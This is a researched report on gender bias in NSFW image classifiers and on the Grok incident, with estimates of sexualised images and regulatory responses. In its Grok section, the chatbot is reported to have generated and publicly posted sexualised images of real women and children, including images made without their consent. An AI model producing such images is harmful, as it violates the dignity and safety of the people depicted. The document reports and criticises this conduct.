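*Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) tested three classifiers on harmless pictures of people from GCC, a collection of captioned web pictures, and MSCOCO, a widely used research dataset. The table converts each classifier's error rates into the number of pictures it would block out of 1,000 harmless pictures of women and 1,000 of men.

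| Classifier | Collection | Women blocked | Men blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's NSFW classifier | GCC | 185 | 7 |
| LAION's NSFW classifier | MSCOCO | 51 | 8 |
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | GCC | 55 | 41 |
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | MSCOCO | 12 | 12 |
| NSFW-CNN | GCC | 12 | 2 |
| NSFW-CNN | MSCOCO | 8 | 2 |

The size of the gap depends heavily on the classifier. Stable Diffusion's checker shows almost no gap between women and men on MSCOCO, though it tends to wrongly flag images of sausages and doughnuts.

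The pictures of women and men weren't matched, so the women may have shown more skin on average. But this difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap for LAION's classifier. Most of the women it flagged were doing ordinary things such as eating, playing sport or posing for a camera. When Leu and colleagues covered random parts of the pictures, covering women's faces changed the score most. In one example, the classifier reacted mainly to a woman's face, although the man beside her wore much less.

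It also flagged 12.3% of the pictures of people aged 15 to 29, but only 3.5% of those aged 30 to 64. Image generators tend to make women look younger than men, which could lead to even more false alarms.

*An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) found a similar bias in tests of three classifiers on paintings and other artworks. Two of the three wrongly flagged pictures of women significantly more often than pictures of men.

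The same errors affect research on bias. If s is the true share of sexualised pictures, r the fraction of those that a classifier catches and f the fraction of harmless pictures it flags, then the measured share is

s·r + (1 − s)·f

Suppose a generator sexualises women and men equally often, in 10% of pictures, and the classifier catches 90% of these. With the GCC error rates for LAION's classifier, a study would measure 26% for women and 10% for men, a gap caused entirely by the classifier's errors.

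*Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) used an NSFW detector to compare generated pictures of people and acknowledges that such detectors may flag women more often than men. Measuring bare skin as well, as Abdel Magid and colleagues did, is a useful check on the detector. Comparing pictures of women before and after a change also removes much of the error, if the detector's false-alarm rate stays the same.

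When a biased classifier filters training data, it removes more harmless pictures of women than of men. At the threshold of 0.7 that Leu and colleagues used, LAION's classifier would keep 815 of 1,000 harmless pictures of women like those in GCC, and 993 of 1,000 such pictures of men. Stability AI filtered the data for Stable Diffusion 2.0 at a threshold of 0.1, apparently with the same classifier. A threshold of 0.1 flags everything that 0.7 does and more, so the filter would have discarded at least 18.5% of harmless pictures of women like those in GCC. OpenAI relaxed its broad filters for DALL·E 3 partly to avoid this problem.

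### Who has to run the checks

All of these checks are optional for open-weight models. Kamachee and colleagues note that anyone who downloaded Stable Diffusion could easily switch off its classifier.

Users of a hosted service can't switch off its checks because they have no access to the code. When OpenAI released DALL·E 2 in 2022, it filtered prompts and finished pictures, required users to register and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers later got some NSFW pictures out of it, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that people used it on a large scale to make sexual images of particular individuals. This protection depends on the operator wanting to prevent such images and putting in enough effort.

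### Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. According to TechSpot, xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" in August 2025 designed to produce NSFW content. In late December, X users began asking Grok's account to undress women and children in real photos, and Grok posted the results publicly.

In the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December. It had posted 311,762 in the nine days before.

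There are several estimates of how many were sexualised:

- The Times ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to find women and one to detect sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. It conservatively put the share of sexualised images of women at 41%, or 1.8 million.
- The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research organisation, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. It classed 65% as sexualised, which implies about three million. This included men and children, and its definition covered swimwear.
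- Bouchaud, in *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the organisation AI Forensics, examined 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January. People in minimal clothing appeared in 53%, and 81% of those people looked like women.

The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and used them to estimate a total of more than 23,000 over 11 days. With so few examples, chance alone could move that estimate by about 20% either way, so the low end would be about 18,000.

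These figures show what happened when a service accepted users' requests for such images, so they don't measure Grok's defaults. Many of the requests were explicit enough for a basic prompt filter to catch. The images would have been harder to catch with an output classifier, because a picture of a woman in a bikini can be harmless and doesn't show whether she agreed to it.

On 3 January, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted a post from Grok's account that admitted "lapses in safeguards". X restricted image generation through the account to paying users on 8 January, which greatly reduced the number of images. A week later, X announced that nobody could use the account to make images of real people in revealing clothes.

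The new rule only partly worked. Conger and colleagues reported on 22 January that Grok now ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's separate app and website still let people generate sexual content in private.

Governments in several countries opened investigations, and some banned Grok, according to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026). Some of the bans ended after the company added safety measures, according to the AI-written summary in OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026).

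In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated content still on the platform. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) recounted Reuters' finding that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects hadn't consented.

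Britain's regulator, Ofcom, began investigating X on 12 January and still hasn't reached a finding. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on 14 October, narrows the case to X's duties to protect people from illegal content. For now, Ofcom has dropped the part about children's access to pornography, after X fixed a fault in its age checks that wasn't directly related to the Grok reports. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

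The European Commission's investigation was also unresolved in early December 2026. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, points out that the Act already required large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. X had published three annual risk reports, and none mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

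Vergnolle also cites internal documents that put Grok's safety team at only two or three people for most of 2025. She argues that the guardrails were missing by choice, and doubts that adding new laws is better than enforcing existing ones. The EU has nevertheless added a ban on AI tools that undress people in photos, which took effect in the first week of December.
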